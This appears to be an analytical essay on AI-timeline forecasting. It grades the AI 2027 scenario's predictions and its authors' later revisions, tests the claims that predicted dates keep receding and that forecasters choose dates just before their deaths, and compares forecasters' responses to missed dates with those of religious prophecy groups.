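Low benchmark scores are weak evidence about the date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can agree about future scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will come, because they disagree about how much the scores mean. Forecasters were generally too optimistic about benchmarks for 2025, but Epoch's writer did not think they should change their views much as a result.

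The time-horizon prediction got two very different grades because the AI 2027 team had published a faulty graph. AI was moving at 66% of the pace of the published curve, but at 104% of the pace of the curve that the team's model typically produces when the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The lower figure is the right one for judging what the team published, while the higher one is more useful for asking whether the model still allowed March 2027. A critic had complained about the graph in 2025, and the team had admitted that it did not represent the model well.

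The prediction about "uplift", or how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers, did worst. A member of the team, commenting at Second Thoughts, said it scored only 17% mainly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting point. As an invented example, suppose the team thought AI was already making research 20% faster in early 2025 and predicted 50% by the end of the year. If the team later puts the year-end figure at 25%, AI has covered only 5 of the expected 30 points, or 17%. But if the true starting point was 5%, AI has covered 20 of those 30 points, or 67%.

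The team had a good reason to lower its starting estimate. After the scenario came out, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them. The low score therefore shows that the team's original starting estimate was wrong, but not necessarily that AI was improving at a sixth of the expected speed.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. Agents were unreliable and struggled to attract ordinary users, while coding agents spread quickly among programmers. The two admitted that their account of how companies train AI was easy to get right because it was already true when they wrote it. One reader replied that nobody had said which company was now in the lead. Another objected that no one can grade a claim that an AI has the right goals until something goes badly wrong.

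### From a pace to a new date

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has an automated coder by January 2027, 21 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months and happen in December 2027. Superintelligence would take 49 months instead of 32 and arrive around May 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave the same range, from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

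This method assumes that the rest of the scenario will slow down by the same proportion as its beginning. That is a large assumption, because the events of 2027 depend on AI speeding up its own research, and this speedup, called uplift, was the item furthest behind schedule. Revenue can exceed the forecast without bringing that speedup any closer.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead thought progress had been closer to the scenario. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast. The two gradings are not directly comparable, because the second dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the programming miss no longer lowered the result. The second also began to estimate the uplift from public and internal AI systems separately.

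The AI 2027 authors praised their section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", but thought the mid-2026 section was less accurate. China had apparently not merged its AI projects. Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents, so the authors doubted that either company had reached the level of security OpenBrain has by then in the story. Their biggest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public mind. The survey they had chosen showed no change, but AI seemed much more prominent to them, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. The survey may have been a poor measure, but they still counted the prediction as an error.

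### Later dates, then earlier ones

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list their past medians in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and give reasons for many of them. The table adds the two later updates. The April 2026 dates are approximate because the authors wrote only that their AGI medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median | Stated reason | What changed |
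|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | At publication | |
| July 2025 | | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and METR's trial | Model and data |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | | Broad agreement with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt | Judgement |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than the scenario. Lifland: first results of a new model | Data for Kokotajlo, model for Lifland |
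| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, with the authors' own adjustments | Model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding | Mostly data, partly an assumption |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New ways to forecast automated coding | Mostly method |

The model behind the later dates came out at the end of December 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Futures Model* that it predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than their old model had, in large part because they now expected AI to help researchers less before that point. Lifland's own forecast moved less than the model's because he had already allowed for mistakes in the old model. In April 2025, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he forecast 2030.

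Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. METR had revised its tests and newer models had done well on them, so Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland lowered his to four and a half.

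Kokotajlo also lowered his assumption about the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him so much. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the lower requirement brings his date forward by about six months, or a third of his total change. The effect is smaller if the doublings speed up, as the authors expect. The rest of his revision was based mostly on new measurements.

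The August update relied less on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. Lifland and colleagues preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding, assuming that the speed-up beyond normal grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at the leading companies were working twice as fast with AI, a speed-up of 1 beyond normal. He thought an automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed, or 19 beyond normal. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings. He estimated five months per doubling, which gives 21 months and a date around May 2028.

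The result depends heavily on the starting figure, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treated a speed-up of 1.04 times, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound. With that figure, the calculation gives the spring of 2030. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about four times, which gives September 2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on coding speed, company revenue and time horizons gave him almost the same date. Their agreement is some reason for confidence, but he had chosen the inputs for all three. The authors acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland looked at those of the simple version before finalizing some of his.

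The AI Futures Project, the authors' organisation, lists no newer timelines update on its blog.

### Did the authors move the goalposts?

In the winter of 2025–26, several news outlets reported the new model as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the headline in Inc said that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 and was now changing his timeline. Lifland and colleagues replied that they had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. They complained that reporters had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median in the new one, and had presented results based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view.

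The complaint about medians matters because the shift to December 2030 is three and a half years from the old mode of mid-2027, but about two and a half from Kokotajlo's old median of 2028. That is still a large change to make in nine months, so the newspapers were right that he had moved his date later but wrong about how far. The authors accepted part of the blame, writing that they had not reported their old medians very prominently. One of them said in a comment on the post by Lifland and colleagues that they had contacted every publication. Only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any mistake.

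The April update soon made the headlines out of date. A year after publication, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was about one year later than his original one. Sympathetic readers had already found the story more accurate than the headlines suggested. One wrote in the same discussion that Claude 4.5 reminded him of the scenario's AI for early 2026, a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management".

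Some of the authors' other changes better support the charge that they moved the goalposts. They replaced the superhuman coder with the automated coder, which they describe as a somewhat weaker milestone. Comparing their 2025 forecast for the superhuman coder with their 2026 forecast for the automated coder therefore makes their timeline look more stable than it was. In August 2026 they also announced that all their forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. They had not made this clear before, and some of the authors had been assuming it while their supporting documents implied the opposite.

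Under the new condition, if a government slows AI down and the dates pass, the forecasts will count as untested, which is how Goertzel describes his own. This condition is easier to check than Goertzel's because a law or a halted training run leaves a public record. Both changes were also announced before the dates arrived, and the original milestones are still on the scenario's website, so anyone can still judge *AI 2027* by the superhuman coder it forecast for March 2027.

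At least one critic has also published predictions that can be checked. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of that year nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". The critic published in advance because he realised that he could not otherwise claim credit for being right. Whether AI is "meaningfully" self-improving could be disputed, since it already helps to write the code for its successors, but a superintelligence in December 2027 would settle the question.

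## Do predicted dates keep receding?

Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then earlier again within about a year, but sceptics often claim that forecasters as a group are more predictable. One claim is that they always predict AI will arrive in about twenty years. Another, the Maes-Garreau claim, is that they predict it will arrive just before their own deaths, so that they will live to benefit. Six cases are too few to settle either claim. Armstrong and his colleague Kaj Sotala tested both in 2012 on a much larger collection of predictions, part of which they misread.

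### What data each claim needs

Testing the first claim requires knowing when each person made a forecast and which year they predicted. If everyone had always predicted 2030, the event would have been 40 years away in 1990 and 20 years away in 2010. If predicted dates recede as fast as time passes, the event stays the same number of years away. Distinguishing these patterns requires forecasts of the same event made over several decades and collected without seeking out famous failures.

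Testing the Maes-Garreau claim also requires the forecasters' ages. If people choose dates they can just live to see, a 30-year-old should put the event about thirty years later than a 60-year-old does. Counting how many people expect it within their lifetimes isn't enough, because a healthy 40-year-old who thinks AI is thirty years away is counted whatever his reasons.

### Ninety-five predictions, one date each

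*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled for the Singularity Institute from a literature search. It held 257 AI predictions made since 1950, including 95 about when human-level AI would arrive. That is a small share of published predictions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, including survey answers.

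Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If someone gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. If someone predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date.

Vinge's 1993 paper shows how much a predicted date can depend on how the prediction is read. Its "within thirty years" gives 2023 if read as an end date and 2008, the midpoint, if read as a range. The midpoint of its 2005 to 2030 window is 2017. These dates are 30, 15 and 24 years after the paper, and Vinge himself gave only the 30-year figure.

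Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, the most common range. They suggested that forecasters favor a date about twenty years away because it makes their work sound relevant, but nobody can prove them wrong until late in their careers. They called the evidence weak, and nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the range. Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years.

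### Has the distance stayed the same?

The cluster shows how far away people most often expect AI to be, but not whether that distance has changed over the decades. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* tested this with a corrected version of the database. The correlation between the year a prediction was made and the predicted number of years until AI was 0.13, where 0 means no linear relationship. It would have been −1 if everyone had predicted the same date. The predicted distances were also similar before and after 2000. These results fit the claim that people keep predicting AI equally far in the future, but most of the predictions came from the last decade or two of the period, so they are weak evidence about the long run.

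The oldest predictions were more optimistic. All six from before 1980 put AI closer than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But an early survey of 63 people by Michie had a median of 50 years. The survey seems to have offered no options between 20 and 50 years, so the true figure could be lower. The early optimism may therefore have been typical only of people who made public statements. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* found a similar difference in later years, when public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of comparable people.

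Armstrong and Sotala also compared the whole set with the 15 predictions that had already failed. The distances to the predicted dates were similar in both, so they suspected that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. AI Impacts objected that short-range predictions fail first. Suppose thirty people make predictions in each of 1990, 2000 and 2010, and each time ten of them say ten years, ten say twenty and ten say thirty. By 2012, 20 of the ten-year predictions and 10 of the twenty-year predictions have failed, but none of the thirty-year ones have. Two-thirds of the failures are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of the whole set, even though forecasters' habits stayed the same. If the failures do resemble the whole set, later forecasters must have behaved differently from earlier ones.

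Even if predicted dates stayed a constant distance ahead, that would not prove that forecasters ignore evidence. Someone who gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it will put the median date about twenty years ahead, and after a decade without AI will still put it about twenty years ahead. Physicists treat the decay of a radioactive atom in the same way, but they have measured the rate on huge numbers of atoms. Nobody knows the yearly chance of AI, so a forecaster who has waited for decades should suspect that it is lower than he thought.

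### Do people predict it just before they die?

The second claim comes from Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. In a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she looked at people who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, each of them expected this to happen around his own seventieth birthday. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

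Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine (not the Kelly who re-examined Dorothy Martin's group), turned Maes's observation into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), naming it after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. The law holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. This is much weaker than what Maes reported, because any date before death satisfies it. Kelly's own collection of singularity predictions doesn't support "most", since only about half met this standard, even assuming that everyone lives to 100.

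Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger version. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If predictions were spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of death, about 17% would fall in that band. AI Impacts, using the corrected data, found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a person's age and how far away they placed AI.

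These results count strongly against the claim as it applies to human-level AI, but they don't show that Maes was wrong about uploading. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that uploading might save a person from death directly, whereas human-level AI would not. People who hope to be uploaded therefore have a stronger reason to want an early date. Testing Maes's claim about uploading would require a new collection of uploading predictions, with the forecasters' ages.

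### The spreadsheet error

The 2012 paper's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 34% were in the 16-to-25-year cluster, compared with 39% of the rest. They concluded that expertise seemed to add nothing.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this comparison rested on a mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts, but it had one for how each person had arrived at a date. That column had eight possible entries, such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". "Expert authority" apparently meant that an expert had relied on his own intuition, or that someone else had relied on experts. It appeared 62 times, the same as the number of experts in their paper.

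An expert who gave reasons for his date could therefore end up among the non-experts, as Goertzel did. Kurzweil, Good, Brooks, Hans Moravec and Jürgen Schmidhuber each had several predictions in the database and appeared in both groups. The comparison was therefore not between two different kinds of people, although these repeated names made up only a little over a tenth of the data and don't explain the whole result.

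Armstrong then redid the analysis with AI Impacts' classification, which separates researchers working on general AI from other AI researchers.

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Among predictions since 2000, the median for other AI researchers was 18 years later than for those working on general AI. The gap doesn't show which group is right, and people who expect general AI soon may be more likely to choose to work on it. Armstrong also warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", and the 13% for "others" could be one prediction out of eight.

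The cluster survives the correction in a weaker form, with the same 36% share now spread over fifteen years instead of ten. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because AI Impacts had also cut the database to 65 predictions and read the dates differently.) The wide disagreement among forecasters and the result on age also survive. The correction doesn't affect Armstrong and Sotala's more general argument for doubting experts on this subject, because that argument didn't depend on the spreadsheet. They argue that people develop good judgement when they learn quickly whether they were right, and someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades to find out.

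### How a bad list creates failed predictions

Kevin Kelly's list did more damage than the spreadsheet because it attributed dates to people who had never predicted them. It gave no sources and listed Bostrom as predicting a singularity in 2004, but he had spread his probability over the whole twenty-first century and beyond. The 2004 date may come from the supercomputer forecast in his 1998 paper, whose earliest date was also 2004.

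The list gave 2005 for Yudkowsky, the early end of his range of 2005 to 2020, but it did not use the early end for everyone. It put Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, under 2070, although he had also given an estimate of 5 to 500 years. The early end of that estimate would have been only five years away.

The list came out in 2007, when the predictions it attributed to Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already failed. A reader who later found Bostrom's actual view, that superintelligence by 2033 was less likely than not, could easily think he had postponed his date by three decades. Yudkowsky could seem to have moved his date from 2005 to 2020, although both years belonged to the same forecast.

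Predicted dates that are too early also count in favour of Kevin Kelly's law, because the forecaster will almost certainly still be alive when they arrive. The law also gained support because some people were left out. Several well-known thinkers expected superintelligent AI only long after their own deaths, but a search for "singularity" would miss those who used other words for it.

### The same people or new ones?

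Even accurate data can mislead if nobody tracks who made each forecast. If ten people predict in 2000 that AI will come in 2020, and the same ten predict in 2010 that it will come in 2030, each has moved the date by ten years. But the first ten could instead keep their original view and stop talking about it, while ten newcomers predict in 2010 that AI will come in 2030. The average forecast is twenty years ahead in both cases, but people changed their forecasts only in the first. The second is turnover, in which new forecasters replace old ones.

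Armstrong and Sotala's database is little help in distinguishing these. AI Impacts' version is even less help, because AI Impacts removed repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. This was sensible for comparing groups, since it kept people who predicted often from being counted several times, but it also removed much of the evidence of individuals changing their dates.

*Futurist Thought and Singularity*, a web page by someone who first estimated a date around 1998, claims that people tend to push their earlier predictions further into the future. This impression can easily form even if nobody changes their prediction. The dates given by Clemmensen (2006), Goertzel (2016) and *AI 2027* could look like one date that slipped by about ten years at a time, but they came from different people and described different events. Vinge and Kurzweil kept their dates for decades. Kokotajlo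 did change his, but his largest known revision was towards an earlier date. According to Lifland and colleagues, his median date for AGI was 2070 in 2018, and 2028 when *AI 2027* came out.

Surveying the same people twice shows whether individuals changed their predictions or the mix of respondents changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked 264 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, though it did not ask when AI would reach human level. After nine months, 74% were within one point of their first answer, while 15% had moved up and 11% had moved down by more than a point. The average rose only slightly because large changes in opposite directions partly offset each other.

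### Recent movement in both directions

Predicted dates have moved earlier in the largest recent surveys. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), their answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, so the distance fell from 45 years to 18. The 2042 date is also no later than the range of roughly 2040 to 2050 that respondents gave in 2012 and 2013 in an older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). These surveys did not follow a fixed panel, so changes in who responded may explain part of the shift. The wording also makes a large difference. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The Forecasting Research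 Institute's experts, using another demanding definition, gave a median of 2050 for AGI if it arrives this century. Some dates have moved later. Kokotajlo and colleagues pushed theirs back in 2025 but moved them earlier again in 2026, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

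## How the responses compare with those of prophecy groups

All three responses that Zygmunt found in religious groups (re-dating, blame-shifting and claimed fulfilment) also occur among the AI forecasters. Some forecasters also disowned their early work or graded their predictions, which his scheme does not cover. The table lists the forecasters' known responses, with seven rows for the six cases because Goertzel and Itskov, who share a case, responded differently.

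| Case | Form of date | What was at stake | Outcome | Response | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Within thirty years of 1993, and a window of 2005 to 2030 | His reputation; he led no group | 2023 passed, 2030 is open | None found | None known |
| Clemmensen | By the end of 2006 | His standing on a list that never adopted his date | Failed | None found after the date | None known |
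| Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute | Nanotechnology by 2010, AI between 2005 and 2020 | His career and donors' money | Failed | Disavowal | It had already changed its mission, and it survived |
| Kurzweil | Lists for 2009, 2019 and 2029; singularity in 2045 | His reputation as a forecaster | 2009 disputed, 2019 mostly false, the rest open | Grading and claimed fulfilment, for 2009 | He kept a large audience |
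| Goertzel | 2016, if people really tried | Support for his AI projects | No singularity; he says the condition was not met | Blame-shifting | His work continued |
| Itskov | 2020 and 2025, given enough support | His own money and his Initiative | 2025 failed; 2020 depends on the version | None found | Unknown |
| *AI 2027* | Dated milestones, with 2027 as the likeliest year | The authors' reputations and their organisation | Early milestones mixed, main date open | Grading, and re-dating that they later partly reversed | The authors kept publishing |

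### The entries that are hard to classify

The label "blame-shifting" describes the kind of explanation Goertzel gave and would apply even if that explanation were true. Goertzel stated his condition in advance, whereas Leland Jensen announced God's reprieve only after the predicted nuclear war did not happen.

Kurzweil counted his supercomputer prediction among his successes, which makes his response claimed fulfilment. It could otherwise count as re-dating, since he accepted that a machine of the predicted speed would not start work until 2012. His defence of his prediction about displays in eyeglasses fits neither category, because he was right about what he had written.

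Kokotajlo moved his dates before the main one arrived, whereas a religious group in Zygmunt's scheme does so after a prediction fails. The table still lists his November 2025 revision as re-dating because he explained it by saying that progress had been slower than in the scenario, and so admitted an error of timing.

Yudkowsky's disavowal may not have been a response to a failed date. He was using one of the notices on his website in 2007 or later, which may have been before his nanotechnology deadline of 2010. William Miller was much more direct. After the last of his dates passed in 1844, he told his followers, "I confess my error and acknowledge my disappointment." Melton describes this as an extreme minority position among the estimated 50,000 Millerites, most of whom went on expecting Jesus to return soon despite his admission.

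A result of "none found" is least informative for Vinge. He died only a year after his first deadline, so his silence is not evidence that he was avoiding the subject.

### What the forecasters have in common with the prophets

Clemmensen's defence of 2006 resembles the disclaimers that Jensen's followers prepared before the comet was due in 1986. Anyone who accepted Clemmensen's explanation for the lack of visible signs had no reason to be troubled by an uneventful year. However, his argument relied on growth in computing, so Bradbury could answer it with facts about chips and bandwidth, which nobody could have done with the claim that God might be testing the sect.

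Kurzweil graded his predictions generously, as did Neal Chase, who claimed a perfect record after a long series of failures. Melton writes that religious groups look for cosmic truths and, unlike tabloid psychics, don't aim for a high percentage of correct predictions. Chase is an exception, and Kurzweil also cares about his percentage. Both men stretched their deadlines, Chase by a biblical "season" and Kurzweil by a year or two. Unlike Chase, Kurzweil published his verdict on each prediction, which let critics check his evidence.

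The Pentecostals who spent 42 days in fallout shelters reread their prophecies afterwards. According to Melton, they found that none had predicted an imminent attack and decided they had misinterpreted the texts. The *AI 2027* team likewise told critics that it had never firmly predicted 2027, but its case is stronger because Alexander had said so when the scenario came out.

Predictions that depend on people's effort also have a religious counterpart. In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, Crockford (2021) compares the optimistic view of technology to postmillennialism, the belief that people bring about the golden age through their own gradual work. If the golden age is late, someone who believes this would naturally suspect that people have not worked hard enough. Goertzel and Itskov both fit this pattern.

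Kurzweil has less room for such an excuse. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, notes that Kurzweil insists his trends continued through wars, plagues and depressions. He can therefore hardly blame a missed date on a recession. Hughes reports that the Extropians, by contrast, blamed government regulation for the disappointing pace of science and medicine, though nobody is known to have used this to explain why the singularity did not come by 2006.

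### Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody is known to have gathered to wait for the singularity, as Dorothy Martin's followers waited for a flying saucer. Technology can produce a shared deadline, as it did with the "Y2K bug", the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Crockford notes that very few problems occurred when the clocks rolled over. But most AI forecasts give a window, a median or a decade, so there is no single date when everyone has to face the failure together.

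Most followers had also given up little for their beliefs. Hughes found it puzzling that so few of the people who feared a machine apocalypse had done more than "contribute a couple of dollars" to research on preventing it. He was exaggerating, since Yudkowsky had built his career on the problem and the investor Peter Thiel was the Singularity Institute's main backer. But if Hughes was right about ordinary followers, they did not meet Festinger's condition that believers must have done things that are hard to undo. The lack of a surge in recruiting after a missed date would then be what Festinger's theory predicts.

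Clemmensen didn't meet the condition of social support either, because Yudkowsky knew of nobody else who had predicted 2006. The theory therefore implies that he would give up, but no known record shows whether he did.

The community also had many rival dates. Hughes wrote that most Singularitarians expected the singularity by 2050, and that only a minority of transhumanists agreed with them. When one person's date failed, others could say that they had never accepted it. Miller's followers could not do this as easily, and Melton reports that fewer of them accepted a new date after each disappointment. But having many dates also makes the shared belief very hard to test, because there is always a later date that has not yet passed.

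Members of the AI communities have also graded their own leaders in public, as Armstrong's volunteers did with Kurzweil and Garfinkel did with Yudkowsky. In *Irrational Certainty*, a post on Singularity Weblog, a transhumanist compared Kurzweil's certainty to that of people who predict the end of the world. Jensen's followers had doubts too, but we know about those doubts mainly from interviews by sociologists.

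Outsiders can check many of the AI predictions, such as a benchmark score or the speed of a supercomputer, but people could argue for years over whether a singularity had happened. AI forecasters could therefore deny that a singularity prediction had failed more easily than Martin could deny that hers had, since everyone in Oak Park could see on 21 December 1954 that there was no flood.

Finally, people who predict advanced AI can also work to build it, whereas Martin could only wait. The political scientists Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that believing in transformative AI creates pressure to develop it before anyone else does. A prediction can therefore help bring about the event, and a forecaster whose date has passed can respond by working harder to build the AI. A predicted date can also set a work schedule, as it did in Yudkowsky's early plan to build an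 AI before nanotechnology arrived.

### Has anyone spiritualized a missed date?

The clearest religious example comes from Miller's movement. Hiram Edson, an Adventist leader in Port Gibson, New York, waited for Jesus with his group in a barn on 22 October 1844. According to Melton, Edson set out after that night to encourage other disappointed believers, and on the way it occurred to him that Miller had the right day, but that Christ had entered the innermost room of the heavenly sanctuary instead of leaving it to come to earth. Those who accepted this explanation became the Seventh-day Adventists.

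Edson kept the date but replaced the visible event with one that nobody could check. No known response to a missed date in the six cases did both. Kurzweil stretched the meaning of "commonly used", but anyone can still look up how many chips were three-dimensional. The Extropy Institute declared its mission "essentially completed", but the mission had no date, and outsiders can judge whether the institute built a culture of activists.

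The closest parallel to the prophecy groups' responses is Kurzweil's change in what he means by 2045. He used to define the event by a comparison of computing capacity, and now defines it as a millionfold expansion of people's own intelligence. He kept the date, but the event became harder to check because, unlike computing capacity, a millionfold increase in a person's intelligence can't be measured on any existing scale. He made this change two decades before the deadline, so it wasn't a response to failure.

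Believers could easily find a spiritual version of the singularity. Hughes describes the "Global Brain" scenario, in which people and machines connected by telecommunications become a collective mind. The futurist John Smart, a supporter, compares this to the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's idea of humanity uniting with God. After 2030, someone could claim that this mind had already awakened and that people were looking for the wrong signs. Vinge had similar ideas but never used them in this way.

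### What scholars of religion say about the dates

Several scholars have described these communities as millenarian, meaning they expect a sudden and total change in the world. Most of these scholars are more interested in what the communities believe than in what happens when a date passes. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, people suffer from the limits of their present bodies, and an imminent and inevitable change will give them new bodies in a perfect world. Geraci thinks these promises influence public debate and research funding, and that this matters "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions", so a missed date does not affect his argument.

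*Transcending Technology* (2008) goes further and calls futurology a new religious movement, citing its charismatic leaders, authoritative texts and notions of salvation. Some political movements also have all of these, and a resemblance to religion doesn't show that a prediction is false. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares evangelical Christians, AI researchers and climate scientists. Its author worries that religious narratives lead people to overrate the danger from AI, but including climate scientists in the comparison shows that readers have to examine the evidence for each catastrophe separately.

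Hughes gives the most detailed history of the groups. He writes that the Extropians dwindled in the 2000s and that a "millennialist spinoff sect", the Singularitarians, took over the apocalyptic message from the mainstream transhumanists. He calls Yudkowsky's institute "messianic" because it hoped to build a machine that would protect humanity from other machines. By his account, the Singularitarians and their libertarian allies gained control of much of the transhumanist movement starting in 2009, after several early predicted dates had passed.

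If so, the missed dates did the movement no obvious harm. But Hughes credits Thiel's money for much of this success, so the success does not show that belief grew stronger. Hughes was also a leader of the left-wing faction that lost the struggle. In an earlier, more conciliatory essay, *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* (Hughes, 2008), he argues that people who know the typical biases of millennial thinking, such as fatalism, can better recognise which warnings are well founded.

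In *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Singler and Watts (2024) write that the goal of human-level AI "always seems to be in the future", and that AI can therefore be viewed as a millenarian project. But the goal of any unfinished project is in the future, including a cure for cancer, so this cannot be enough to make a project millenarian. The argument would be stronger if the expected date had stayed the same distance away for decades, but in AI Impacts' surveys that distance has shrunk by more than half since 2016.

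Fisher and Severini more usefully distinguish people who consider the transformation inevitable from those who consider it likely. They put Kurzweil in the first group, since he has called the singularity humanity's "destiny", and Bostrom in the second. Bostrom's view depends on technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being possible. A missed date should make someone in Bostrom's position slightly less confident, while someone who considers the transformation inevitable can conclude only that it is taking longer than expected.

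### How to tell learning from rescue

Most Singularitarians angrily reject the comparison with religion, according to Hughes, though Kurzweil has joked about it by publishing a picture of himself as a street prophet. Hughes quotes a Wikipedia list of differences between Singularitarianism and religion, which he presumes a Singularitarian wrote. According to the list, the singularity's outcome is uncertain and depends on what people do, and believers base their expectations on evidence.

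By this reasoning, changing a date is ordinary learning rather than an attempt to rescue a prophecy, as when a builder finds rotten beams and gives the customer a later date. This is a good reply, so a changed date tells us very little by itself. Chase and Kokotajlo both changed theirs. It matters more whether the forecaster would have responded differently to different evidence. Four tests can help us judge this, though they come from reasoning about the problem and nobody has validated them on a large set of forecasters.

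One test is whether the forecaster said beforehand what would count as failure. The roboticist Rodney Brooks did this on 1 January 2018, when he gave each of his predictions about technology a "by" date, a "no earlier than" date or both, or marked it as not happening before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard*, he adds dated comments in a separate column, so readers can compare them with what he first wrote. Brooks is often sceptical, and his "no earlier than" predictions fail if the technology arrives sooner.

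Another test is whether forecasters revise their estimates in both directions, though not necessarily equally often. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening by 2030. He thinks there is a 25% chance of a breakthrough next year, which would raise his estimate to 80%, and that otherwise he will lower it to 40%. His expected estimate next year is still 50% (0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40), as it should be, because if he expected to be less confident next year, he should be less confident now. He will probably lower his estimate, but a rise would be three times as large as a fall. A few small revisions in one direction are therefore no sign of bias, but a long series without any large revisions in the other direction is suspicious.

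It also matters whether the forecaster names his errors before a critic does, and whether he changes his plans. Plans can change for other reasons, though. The Singularity Institute stopped hurrying to build an AI before its dates had failed. Jensen's ordinary followers are a clearer example of people learning from a failed prediction. They built shelters in 1980 but hardly prepared for the comet in 1986, even though their leaders kept making predictions.

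Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and *AI 2027* give different results.

| Test | *AI 2027* | Kurzweil on 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated what would count as failure | Mostly: many milestones had dates and numbers | Partly: he named the year, but used words such as "disappearing" and gave no margin for lateness |
| Revised in both directions | Yes: later in 2025, earlier in 2026 | No: he kept his main dates |
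| Named errors unprompted | Often, but a critic found the faulty graph | Rarely: he admitted three errors out of 147 after a blogger had listed seven |
| Changed plans | Rebuilt the forecasting model | No known change of method |

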